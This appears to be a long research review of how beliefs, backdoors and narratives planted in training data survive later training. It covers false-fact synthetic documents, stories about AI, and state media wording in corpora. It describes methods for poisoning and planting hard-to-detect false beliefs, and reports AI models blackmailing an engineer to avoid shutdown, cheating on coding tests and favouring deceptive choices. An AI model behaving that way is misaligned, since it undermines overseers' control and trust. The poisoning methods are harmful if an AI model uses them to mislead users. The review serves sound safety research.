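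Even for backdoors, the 250-document threshold applies only to planting a behaviour, not to making it last. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text. The backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had distributed the planted examples. They did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors survived post-training.

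### How far the designs are from commercial training

The largest model trained from scratch in these belief experiments had 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained it on only about 5% of the data used for the full version, and it averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the full version. A model that has learned less has less knowledge that conflicts with a false claim, so these experiments may overstate how readily a commercial model would accept one.

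Post-training was also short and simple. Graf and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues added preference training, but neither used reinforcement learning. Neither group tried to correct the planted preferences, so any loss of them was a side effect of training on other things. A commercial developer might train a model directly to give balanced answers about a disputed war. That could remove more of a planted narrative, or it could change how the model answers political questions while the narrative still appears in summaries or fiction.

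The most serious gap may be the subject matter, since most of these experiments planted preferences or isolated facts. The bushfire posts did assign blame, but they were used to train a model that had already been pretrained, and their effect was not measured after later post-training. None of these studies planted a full narrative in pretraining and measured how much of it remained in the finished assistant.

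Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers include harmless backdoors in full-scale pretraining runs, at several different shares of the training data, and check which ones survive to the end. The same method would work for a harmless narrative about invented people and events. It would also reduce the need for an expensive clean twin (a second model trained without the narrative), because a model that had never seen the narrative could repeat it only by chance.

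## Tests of how deeply models hold planted beliefs

A model may assign a planted answer slightly more probability than the true one without using it for anything else. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested whether a model applies a planted claim to distantly related subjects, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally like real knowledge. Claims that were already plausible to the model did well on most of these tests. When the model examined claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world, it often abandoned them.

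### Planting beliefs with synthetic documents

In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers train a model on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues started from their description of a world in which the claim is true and had a model use it to write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, to predict the text, as in pretraining.

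Planting beliefs by training a finished assistant is popular because it takes one short run, while real pretraining experiments are slow. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* that after every change to the planted text in a pretraining experiment, researchers must repeat all of post-training before they can measure the effect.

With this shortcut, the planted documents come last, so no later training weakens their effect. They also make up about half of the training text, compared with at most 0.1% in the pretraining experiments. The tests therefore show how well a new belief withstands challenge, but not how much of it would survive later training or whether it would steer later reinforcement learning.

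Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims, one at a time, and compared training on synthetic documents with two methods that take less compute. One was prompting, which puts the claim in the model's instructions. The other was mechanistic editing, which alters the weights that link a subject to a fact.

### Use in distant reasoning

One planted claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model would use this claim without being asked about it, Slocum and colleagues gave it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, writing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's equipment budget. The budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. In their example of a budget estimate, the trained model used 450°F in its reasoning.

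Synthetic documents and prompting both led models to use planted claims in this way, though less reliably when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. Mechanistic editing mostly failed. It links one subject to one object, and the researchers struggled to combine many links into a coherent account.

The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts had produced them. More variety made little difference to direct answers but greatly increased the model's use of the claim in distant reasoning. An audit that uses only direct questions could therefore miss much of the difference between a story that many outlets retell in their own words and one that they copy.

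Models also gave the planted answer just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, although the documents were all in English. But Churina and colleagues' models often gave unclear answers in Russian. Those models were much smaller and learned from short statements, and either difference could explain the result.

Planted opinions may not generalise as well as planted facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents shifted the sentiment of the models' answers to direct questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on practical tasks. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views did affect the models' behaviour on a practical task that tested for gender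 bias.

This result may differ from the oven example because the tasks differ. Code for an oven needs a temperature, which the planted claim supplies, while a low opinion of factory farming rarely determines how to complete a task. If this explanation is right, the factual parts of a political narrative would affect a model's practical work more easily than its judgements about who is to blame.

### Scrutiny and challenge

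Slocum and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning weakened belief in six planted claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. Reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens did not consistently reduce belief, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one case, it considered both baking temperatures, acknowledged that 350°F was common advice, and still chose the planted 450°F.

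The planted claim most like a political narrative was about a 2022 referendum in Kansas, in which voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion rights from the state constitution. In the planted account, the amendment passed by 52% to 48% because of high rural turnout and a campaign that promised only "reasonable restrictions".

In the published examples, the trained model still reported this result after being told it had just learned something false. It couldn't find the error in its own answer when asked to look for one. In a debate with a second model, it defended the result by citing the turnout and the campaign message. A model given the same account only in its instructions rejected it in the first two tests and conceded in the debate that the story didn't make sense.

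The example gives some support to the idea that the parts of a narrative reinforce one another, since the model used the planted causes to answer objections. But nobody planted the result without its causes for comparison. The challenge was also fairly weak, because the second model mostly attacked the story's internal logic and never presented the real result.

Presenting the true account had much more effect. Belief in the planted claims fell substantially when the researchers simulated a web search that returned it. But a search that returned the false account swayed the original model about as strongly, though that model had never been trained on the planted documents. Models are evidently strongly influenced by whatever a search returns. A chatbot with web access could therefore answer correctly while the planted belief remained in its weights, and the false answers could return when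 search was switched off.

### Probes of internal activity

A model could also learn to assert a claim while still representing it as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on the model's internal activity as it processed true and false statements about general knowledge. They then applied the probe to the planted claims and the facts those claims had replaced. In models trained on synthetic documents, the probe usually classed the planted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the least plausible claims.

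Prompted models also passed this probe's test, although they abandoned their claims under pressure. Passing is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change, so the researchers devised a stricter test. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects about which they had planted nothing. They then trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects at a time and tested it on the one left out. Because some of the planted claims were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising machine-written text.

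The stricter probe detected most of the false claims. The claims it missed were all about recent events, the type that conflicts least with a model's other knowledge. The researchers report results by type of claim and give no separate figure for the cake temperature, but claims of its type were generally detectable. A model can apparently use and defend a claim while still representing it differently from what it learned in pretraining.

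However, a detectable difference does not prove that the model disbelieves the planted claims, because the probe may have picked up traces of the synthetic documents' style. For example, those documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text.

### Fit with existing knowledge, in models and people

Plausibility made the biggest difference to how synthetic documents performed:

| Type of claim | Example | Use in distant reasoning | Under scrutiny and debate | Stricter probe |
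|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less reliable | Often gives way | Detects it |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Frequent | Mostly holds | Detects it |
| Event before the training cutoff | Kansas voters passed the amendment | Frequent | Mostly holds | Misses 3 of 5 |
| Event after the cutoff | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariffs within days | Frequent, but the original model often agreed already | Mostly holds | Misses all |

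The gravity claim is an example of a brittle belief. The trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model still had the correct physics, though ordinary questions did not bring it out.

Before training the model on the false claims, the researchers measured the probability it assigned to the false answer to a multiple-choice question about each one. On most of their tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how well the claims took hold.

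The outcome resembles the German findings, in which Nazi schooling had more effect where anti-Semitism was already common, but the evidence doesn't show that the cause is the same. The German voting records describe a child's surroundings, not what the child already believed, and those surroundings could keep reinforcing the message. The model study looked at what the model itself already believed, and the researchers tested the model straight after training, before any later reinforcement.

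Resistance also seems to work differently in models than in people. Nazi radio backfired in places with little prejudice, as though listeners reacted against the speaker, but Slocum and colleagues found almost no such reaction in their model. When they rewrote their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, belief stayed the same. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief on some tests, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that models favour formal prose. Belief in the gravity claim was weaker because the claim conflicted with everything else the model had learned about physics.

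Most political narratives don't involve that kind of conflict. No law of nature rules out the claim that one government provoked another, so such accounts are closer to the Kansas claim than to the gravity claim, and they could be similarly hard to dislodge by argument. But Slocum and colleagues note that they tested isolated factual beliefs, not large systems of connected beliefs or beliefs about right and wrong.

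### Documents that call the claim false

Labelling a document as false does little to stop a model from learning its content. In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues began every document with a notice that the text was synthetic and had been inserted to make models believe something false. In another, the notice also listed which parts were untrue. Both notices weakened belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones.

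The model could understand the notice, and it readily identified the documents as false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy. But in training it still learned to predict the text that followed the notice. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) call models' failure to learn negations in training "negation neglect".

A warning did work when the researchers put it in a model's instructions. They trained the model on conversations in which the instructions described the claim as false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer asserted the claim. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective when placed at the top of a document.

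These results suggest that attaching a warning label to state media articles in a training corpus would be a poor defence against a plausible narrative. They don't mean that fact-checks spread the stories they debunk, because these documents contained one disclaimer and then asserted the claim at length, while a fact-check usually argues against the story throughout.

### Damage to unrelated beliefs

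Training a finished assistant on documents that plant one belief can also change beliefs the documents never mention. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on documents about one of four unusual behaviours, such as a strong concern for animal welfare. The documents also referred to invented entities, which the model came to treat as real, as intended. But the model also became more inclined to treat other invented things as real, an effect the researchers call reality drift. One example was Orrenhaus Labs, a name they had made up for the test.

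Researchers measured the model's belief by asking it whether something was real or fictional and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. The original model gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real. After training on the planted documents, it gave him a 55% chance.

Grafting was their attempt to avoid the damage. They trained the base model on the same documents, recorded how much each weight changed, and added those changes to the finished assistant:

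W_grafted = W_assistant + (W_base after documents − W_base)

The grafted model gave Harry Potter a 25% chance of being real. The table compares the two methods on Qwen3-14B, for the four behaviours and for five false claims from Mayne and colleagues. Scores run from 0 to 100. A larger gap means the model separates real things from made-up ones more clearly.

| Measure | Original assistant | Documents applied to the assistant | Grafted from the base model |
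|---|---|---|---|
| **Four behaviours** | | | |
| Belief in the documents' invented entities | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| Gap between real and made-up things | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Gap between real things and famous fiction | 84.8 | 38.6 | 63.0 |
| Decisiveness of preferences | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| **Five false claims** | | | |
| Belief in the claims | 9.8 | 84.2 | 81.8 |
| Gap between real and made-up things | 87.3 | 60.3 | 80.5 |
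| General capability | 78.9 | 66.3 | 78.1 |
| Decisiveness of preferences | 65.3 | 33.1 | 60.1 |

For the behaviours, direct training shrank the gap between real and made-up things by 56 points, and grafting shrank it by 18. For the false claims, direct training shrank the gap by 27 points and grafting by 7. The second comparison is fairer because the researchers stopped the direct training when belief reached about the same level as with the graft.

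Without such matching, grafting can look gentler partly because it instils less of the planted behaviour. In Llama 3.3 70B, the score for showing that behaviour rose from 27.2 to 74.6 with direct training, but only to 42.5 with grafting.

Nutter and colleagues think the damage occurs because direct training disturbs what the model learned in post-training. Their experiment on Olmo 3 supports this. They trained a set of weight changes at each of several stages of the model's development, then applied each set to the finished model. Only the changes trained before post-training avoided most of the reality drift.

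*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* confirms that more than one research group has found the problem. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. A model trained on documents about thousands of facts, where each document began by stating its fact, kept most of this ability.

Researchers who plant beliefs after post-training can therefore mistake general credulity for deep belief in one claim. They can check for this by also asking the model about unrelated made-up things. Slocum and colleagues' results are probably less affected than the table suggests, because they opened each document with a fixed tag that the model did not learn to produce. When Nutter and colleagues added such a tag, the average probability that the model gave to made-up things being real fell from 58.8% to 27.7% under direct training.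 The tag also weakened the planted behaviours by 12.8 points on average.

These shortcuts can also overstate how well planted behaviour survives post-training. Nutter and colleagues compared them with the real sequence, in which planted text comes before post-training. They trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on the animal welfare documents mixed with ordinary text, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. The finished model scored 46 for showing the planted behaviour, compared with 29 for a control that had never seen the documents. A model that received the documents after post-training scored 66, and a grafted model scored 72.

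The planted behaviour was 17 points stronger than in the control when the model was trained on the documents before post-training, and 37 points stronger when it was trained on them afterwards. Planting after post-training therefore made the behaviour look about twice as strong as it would have been in the usual training order, and grafting did not correct this overestimate.

All three models gave the documents' invented entities a 94% to 95% chance of being real, against 53% in the control. This belief was as strong after post-training as in models that had no post-training after the documents, even though the behaviour was much weaker. The model trained in the usual order also showed almost no reality drift. These results come from one behaviour in one model, with far less post-training than a commercial assistant receives, but they suggest that post-training may leave a planted belief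 in place while weakening the behaviour meant to accompany it.

### Training against what a model knows

False training data can also affect how a model behaves towards users. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but individually harmless answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness, trained a separate model on each, and measured how often the models gave misaligned (broadly harmful) answers to unrelated questions. For models trained on wrong mathematics answers, the share rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst.

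The trained models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely, but on multiple-choice questions they still assigned a higher probability to the true answer. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

A test of the idea on single facts used 12 facts from Wikipedia's current events pages. For each fact, models were trained on one of two sets of answers. One set came from a model told to assert a false version of the fact, and the other came from a model given a coherent story in which the false version was true. Training on the story-based answers led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on the other set, misalignment was higher the more strongly a probe still favoured the true version, with a correlation of 0.96.

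The two sets of answers also differed in wording, so the comparison does not prove that disbelief was the cause. The researchers also did not test synthetic document fine-tuning, which can plant beliefs more deeply. But if their explanation is right, a plausible, coherent narrative would be harder to dislodge than a crude falsehood and less likely to cause odd behaviour that prompts an investigation. Screening the training text for harmful content would not help much either, since a standard safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset.

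## Planted stories about AI and their fate in later training

Researchers have studied stories about AI more closely than any other kind of narrative planted in training data. In a typical story, an AI could gain by deceiving its developers, and the text describes what it does and why. Unlike a state's account of a war, these stories are about the kind of system that learns from them, so they might affect what a model does as well as what it says. The experiments therefore measure the model's choices rather than whether it repeats the story.

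Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that a model trained on accounts of misbehaving AI comes to behave that way. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what different kinds of characters do. Its developer then has it play an AI assistant. If the AIs in its training text often deceive people or seek power, the model becomes more likely to have the assistant do so too. The web contains many such accounts, from science fiction to technical papers on how AI could go wrong. The same mechanism could also help developers, since stories about well-behaved AIs should make good behaviour more likely.

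### Models that differed only in their text about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text after a keyword filter had removed most documents about AI. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved well in the positive documents and badly in the negative ones. Both kinds were written as news articles, research papers, film plots and science fiction, and gave the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative.

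The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the new system share the developers' goals, or can make it loyal to the AI's own values while it appears obedient to evaluators. The documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents for them, to see whether the effect would spread to them.

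The base model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time on questions that the documents covered and 40% of the time on the textbook questions. Adding positive documents lowered these rates to 9% and 6%. Negative documents had a much weaker effect, raising the rate to 51% on the covered questions and leaving it at 40% on the textbook questions.

All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference training on about 270,000 pairs of answers. Tice and colleagues also trained versions that saw the added documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training at the end. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action on the covered questions. The last column gives retention, calculated against the model trained on ordinary text.

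| Text about AI | Base model | Assistant | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 41.0% | |
| Mostly filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% | 70% |
| Positive documents throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 81% |
| Positive documents in midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% | 54% |
| Positive documents at the very end | 0.9% | 14.4% | 61% |
| Negative documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | Effect reversed |
| Negative documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 26% |
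| Negative documents at the very end | 73.5% | 47.5% | 23% |

These figures come from assistants whose instructions began "You are an AI assistant", the closest match to the wording the researchers used for the base models. Without that instruction, retention was 61% for positive documents throughout training and 30% for filtering. Either way, the effect of the positive documents lasted far better than the company preferences Graf and colleagues planted, of which their largest model kept about 14%. Tice and colleagues used at least ten times as large a share of planted text, and their documents closely matched the test questions.

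Documents added late changed the base model most, but a smaller share of their effect survived post-training. This fits the finding by Feng and colleagues that early exposure makes later learning more durable. However, the models trained on positive documents throughout were also trained on eleven times as many tokens of them, so the comparison doesn't separate timing from quantity.

Surprisingly, the model that had seen the negative documents throughout training became a better-behaved assistant than the control, which was trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. Only the model that saw the negative documents late in training became a worse-behaved assistant than the control. The researchers could afford only one training run per condition, at about $35,000 each, so some of these differences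 may be due to chance.

### What filtering and fiction added

Filtering reduced the base model's rate from 45% to 31% on the covered questions and from 40% to 22% on the textbook ones. This is the best evidence that ordinary web text about AI makes models behave worse. But the filter was crude. It flagged 9.3% of pretraining documents, and its most common triggers included technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing neutral text about AI rather than stories about dangerous machines.

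Filtering added little once a model had been trained on the positive documents. Among the assistants trained on them throughout, the rate was 10.6% with filtering and 12.4% without. Tice and colleagues conclude that giving a model good examples matters more than removing bad ones. Filtering also leaves a model with little text about AI to draw on when it has to act as one, and the filtered base model's answers on personality tests were closer to random guessing.

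General fiction about friendly AI worked much less well than the main documents, which were about specific choices. The researchers rewrote out-of-copyright books, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, to include a kind AI companion. In a separate set, they used nearly 29,000 stories about an invented kind of being with admirable principles. Much of the text in these stories described scenery and plot, and the well-behaved character was often not the protagonist. The stories were also less like the test, which suggests that some of the fall from 45% to 9% reflects how closely the main documents matched the questions.

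### Harmless fine-tuning afterwards

Companies that adapt a chatbot often fine-tune it on material unrelated to safety. To imitate this, Tice and colleagues trained their finished assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. Each assistant's rate of bad choices generally stayed close to its level at the end of post-training, regardless of what text about AI it had been trained on earlier.

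The researchers first reported, from a smaller test, that some assistants returned to their base models' rates, but they dropped that finding when the larger test did not reproduce it. The current evidence therefore indicates that ordinary fine-tuning neither weakens what remains of the stories nor restores what post-training removed. This evidence covers one type of fine-tuning, and some of the fine-tuning data was in the same multiple-choice format as the test.

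### Effects near the stories and far from them

Choosing between two written options differs greatly from what a deployed model does. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of positive documents, another on the same amount of negative ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not hide the documents' effect.

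On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together than in the original study. The pattern mostly disappeared on seven chat tests, which covered behaviors such as deceiving users, sabotaging oversight, and blackmailing someone to avoid replacement. The model trained on positive documents and the one trained on negative documents usually scored about the same, and each did at least as well as the model that had seen neither. On one test, the model trained on negative documents behaved better than the one trained on positive documents. Average scores did not differ significantly on tasks where the models acted as agents, including impossible coding problems that gave them a reason to cheat.

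OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made AI misbehaviour more salient to the model, which may have helped it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. If so, the documents' effect outside the original questions came mainly from their discussion of misbehaviour, and the moral of each story made little difference. Scores on all but one of the chat tests also improved as reinforcement learning went on, even though none of that training was about safety.

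Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that stories could affect behaviour in situations they did not describe. The test put a model in charge of a company's email, gave it a goal, and let it discover that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the principles Anthropic wants it to follow, and on fiction about AIs acting on those principles. Training on a large set of this material reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Training on only 14 million tokens of fiction also reduced misbehaviour on tests of this kind.

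So stories that are far from the test sometimes still have an effect. The content of the stories may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's documents described particular choices by many different AIs, while Anthropic's described one character in depth, including its values and reasons for acting. Many of the stories narrated how an AI thought through a difficult but ordinary conversation. In the rewritten novels that did poorly for Tice and colleagues, the AI was often a supporting character. But the models also differed, and nobody has tested both kinds of document on the same model.

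### Later training that agrees, disagrees or is silent

Anthropic also tested whether the effect survives reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on the constitution documents, and then rewarded all of them for harmless behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, the versions that started out better behaved kept their lead throughout. This is the clearest case of a planted narrative's effect persisting through reinforcement learning. But the rewards encouraged the same behaviour as the documents, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if later training encouraged something else.

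Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested that directly. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign cargo runs to ships' crews. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter that shares out work fairly among qualified crews, and another described clerks who pick the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other. The model then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the fair choice of crew was also the cheapest.

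The researchers then tested both models on cases where the charter's crew was not the cheapest. The model trained on charter documents chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, and the model trained on the other documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The training examples were compatible with either motive, so the documents determined which one each model learned.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk acted on the opposite motive. The charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13%, and the other model's preference for the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. The remaining 98% of examples did not indicate which motive was right, so this small share was all the relevant evidence in the fine-tuning data, and it contradicted the documents. Similarly, the influence of the 250 poisoned documents depended on the absence of competing data.

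The overridden model could still recite the charter, scored about the same as the unaltered model on a quiz about the rules, and was as likely to say it preferred following rules to making a profit. An auditor who only talked to the two models would have found almost no difference between them. A narrative that no longer affects a model's decisions may still appear in its conversation.

Changing the training method had a similar effect. In a smaller experiment with one of Google's Gemma models, Baines and colleagues taught the task either with examples or by reinforcement learning, using only cases where both motives gave the same answer. The charter documents increased charter-following by 34% after training on examples, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned first, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter documents but still chose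 the cheapest crew.

Sometimes later training neither supports nor contradicts what the documents taught. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on examples that demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. The model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model not trained on the charter. In a Gemma model about a quarter of the size, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both gains shrank when the documents described these two rules without worked examples. The documents had some influence where the fine-tuning gave no guidance, but not enough for a developer to rely on.

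### New associations and existing ones

Planted text may also last better when it creates a link between two ideas than when it has to break an existing one. *Shallow Beliefs* tested both on Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Slocum and colleagues had used. The link to be broken was between cheating and general misbehaviour. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests, such as by ending the program before the tests run, can also become more deceptive and more willing to harm people in unrelated situations. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during this training that cheating is acceptable, is a known remedy.

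In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to give the model the same message in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 documents that portrayed cheating as useful because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model adopted this view, defended it in debate, and judged its own cheating more favourably. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating.

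Models trained on the documents misbehaved more after learning to cheat, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that were not trained on them. Inoculation prompting worked as expected in the same experiment. The documents were supposed to break the link between cheating and misbehaviour, but the researchers think the documents may have strengthened it.

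Next, they planted a link that the model did not already have. About 19,000 documents said that models which cheat on tests tend to judge ethical questions by consequences. Neither the documents nor learning to cheat had much effect alone on the model's ethical answers. But a model that was trained on the documents and then learned to cheat based its answers on consequences much more often.

Jose and Stastny discuss a similar result from *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), in which Li, Wichers and colleagues planted documents linking certain cheese preferences with pro-American values. Fine-tuning a model on one trait then led it to show the other. The link was arbitrary, so nothing in the model's earlier training opposed it.

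A third experiment used an invented word so that the planted association would be new. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added the word to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model. They trained the model on documents saying that AIs may misbehave for research purposes when the word is present, but behave normally otherwise. After ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned it on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with the word in the model's instructions.

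With the word removed, the model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same instructions but had not been trained on the documents. On six broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. The model still learned harmless features of the training examples, such as answering in German. However, the effect did not appear reliably in models with 30 billion or 550 billion parameters, and instructions resembling those used in training could bring back the bad behaviour without the word. Inoculation prompting worked at least as well.

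The positive documents in the study by Tice and colleagues fit the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned their assistants on similar dangerous advice, every assistant became broadly misaligned, whichever text about AI it had been trained on earlier. The positive documents had made good behaviour more likely by default, but they did not prevent assistants trained to give bad advice from behaving badly in general.

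The distinction between making and breaking links is still a hypothesis. Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of coding tasks, and their two sets of documents differed in other ways besides whether the link was new. If the hypothesis is right, a political narrative should last best when it supplies a cause or culprit for an event the model has no settled explanation for. If the narrative has to displace an established explanation, the model could come to agree with it without changing how it responds to later training.

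### Comparing the experiments

| Study | Model | Planted text | Later training | Test and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | 5.5 billion tokens on AIs' choices | Chat and preference training | Questions matching the documents: most of the positive effect remained |
| OpenAI | About the size of o4-mini | 340 million tokens from the same collection | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, no safety training | Same questions: smaller effect. Chat and agent tests: no consistent effect |
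| Kutasov and colleagues | Smaller Claude model | Constitution documents, in three of four versions | Chat training, then rewards for harmlessness | Blackmail and other behaviour: better versions kept their lead |
| Baines and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million tokens on a charter | Chat training, then 8,192 task examples | Choosing crews: 90% followed the charter, or 13% after 164 contrary examples |
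| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | 200 million tokens approving of cheating | Rewards for cheating | Audits and simulated workplaces: more misbehaviour than without the documents |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Nemotron 3 Super, 120 billion parameters | 300 million tokens on an invented word | Chat training, then dangerous advice | Six tests without the word: 17% misbehaviour, against 41% |

The amount of planted text alone doesn't explain the disagreements. OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Tice and colleagues got a large effect on their own questions with 500 million, and Anthropic got a large effect on blackmail with far fewer. Baines and colleagues varied the amount from 1 million to 1 billion tokens across several models and found that the content of the later fine-tuning mattered more. More text helped in Anthropic's experiments, where nothing in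 the later training opposed it.

Model size has no simple relationship to the results either. The charter documents had no effect on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, but the invented word worked less reliably at 550 billion parameters than at 120 billion. The results depend more on what the later training rewards and how closely the test resembles the documents than on either quantity.

### Does post-training outweigh the stories?

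Critics sometimes object that warnings about the dangers of AI could cause the behaviour they describe. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that post-training matters much more than anything in the pretraining data. The group publishes scenarios of AI development, and Tice and colleagues drew on one of them for their test questions.

Its main example is Claude 4, which was trained on many stories about murderous robots yet mostly behaved like the helpful assistant Anthropic had trained it to be. It also cites a 2025 experiment by Hu at Anthropic in which training on documents saying that Claude often cheats made a model cheat more, but even simple post-training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the effect. The group expected reinforcement learning to take up a growing share of training and so have more influence on models'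 values.

OpenAI's results support this view, since reinforcement learning on mathematics and code had more influence than the stories on nearly every realistic test. The 164 examples that overrode 190 million tokens of documents also support it, as does a comparison by Tice and colleagues. They found that Olmo 3 7B, a model of similar size with far more training and no planted stories, chose the bad action 13.6% of the time, almost as rarely as their best assistant.

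Later training can outweigh a planted story without erasing it. Tice and colleagues trained models on different text and then gave them identical post-training. Large differences between the models remained, and hundreds of millions of tokens of harmless fine-tuning did not eliminate them. Even a large amount of post-training can leave the influence of earlier text in place if none of it addresses the behaviour in question.

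Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials in one experimental scenario. Its researchers now think the main cause was a gap in post-training. Almost all of the safety training consisted of conversations without tool use, so in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

Several findings support that explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though its safety training applied mainly to an AI called Claude. Adding fiction about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour with no change to post-training. Reinforcement learning also reduced it, which is evidence against faulty rewards as the cause. However, these findings don't show that particular stories caused the blackmail, and fiction about well-behaved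 AIs could help a model even if fiction about badly behaved ones had not caused the problem.

AI Futures Project has a stronger case when it says that a single scenario is a negligible part of the training data. Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million documents for their experiments, and even the negative ones spread throughout training did not make the finished assistant behave worse. AI Futures Project adds that if stories do matter, developers can filter them out or write better ones, which is more practical than asking everyone to stop discussing the risks.

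## Audits of state media narratives in deployed models

Outsiders can't train a copy of a commercial model without state media in its data, so the strongest evidence that state media influences such models is indirect. Waight and colleagues assembled this evidence from six studies, five of them about China, that trace state wording from the web into training data and then look for its effects in models' answers. Audits of chatbots that search the web usually measure which pages a chatbot finds rather than what it learned in training, and news reports have often confused the two.

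### Chinese state wording in training data

Waight and colleagues looked for state-coordinated media in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. State-coordinated media is news text that a government scripted or selected. They used about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed a script from the central government and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They counted a CulturaX page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. Two research assistants read sample pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other 95%.

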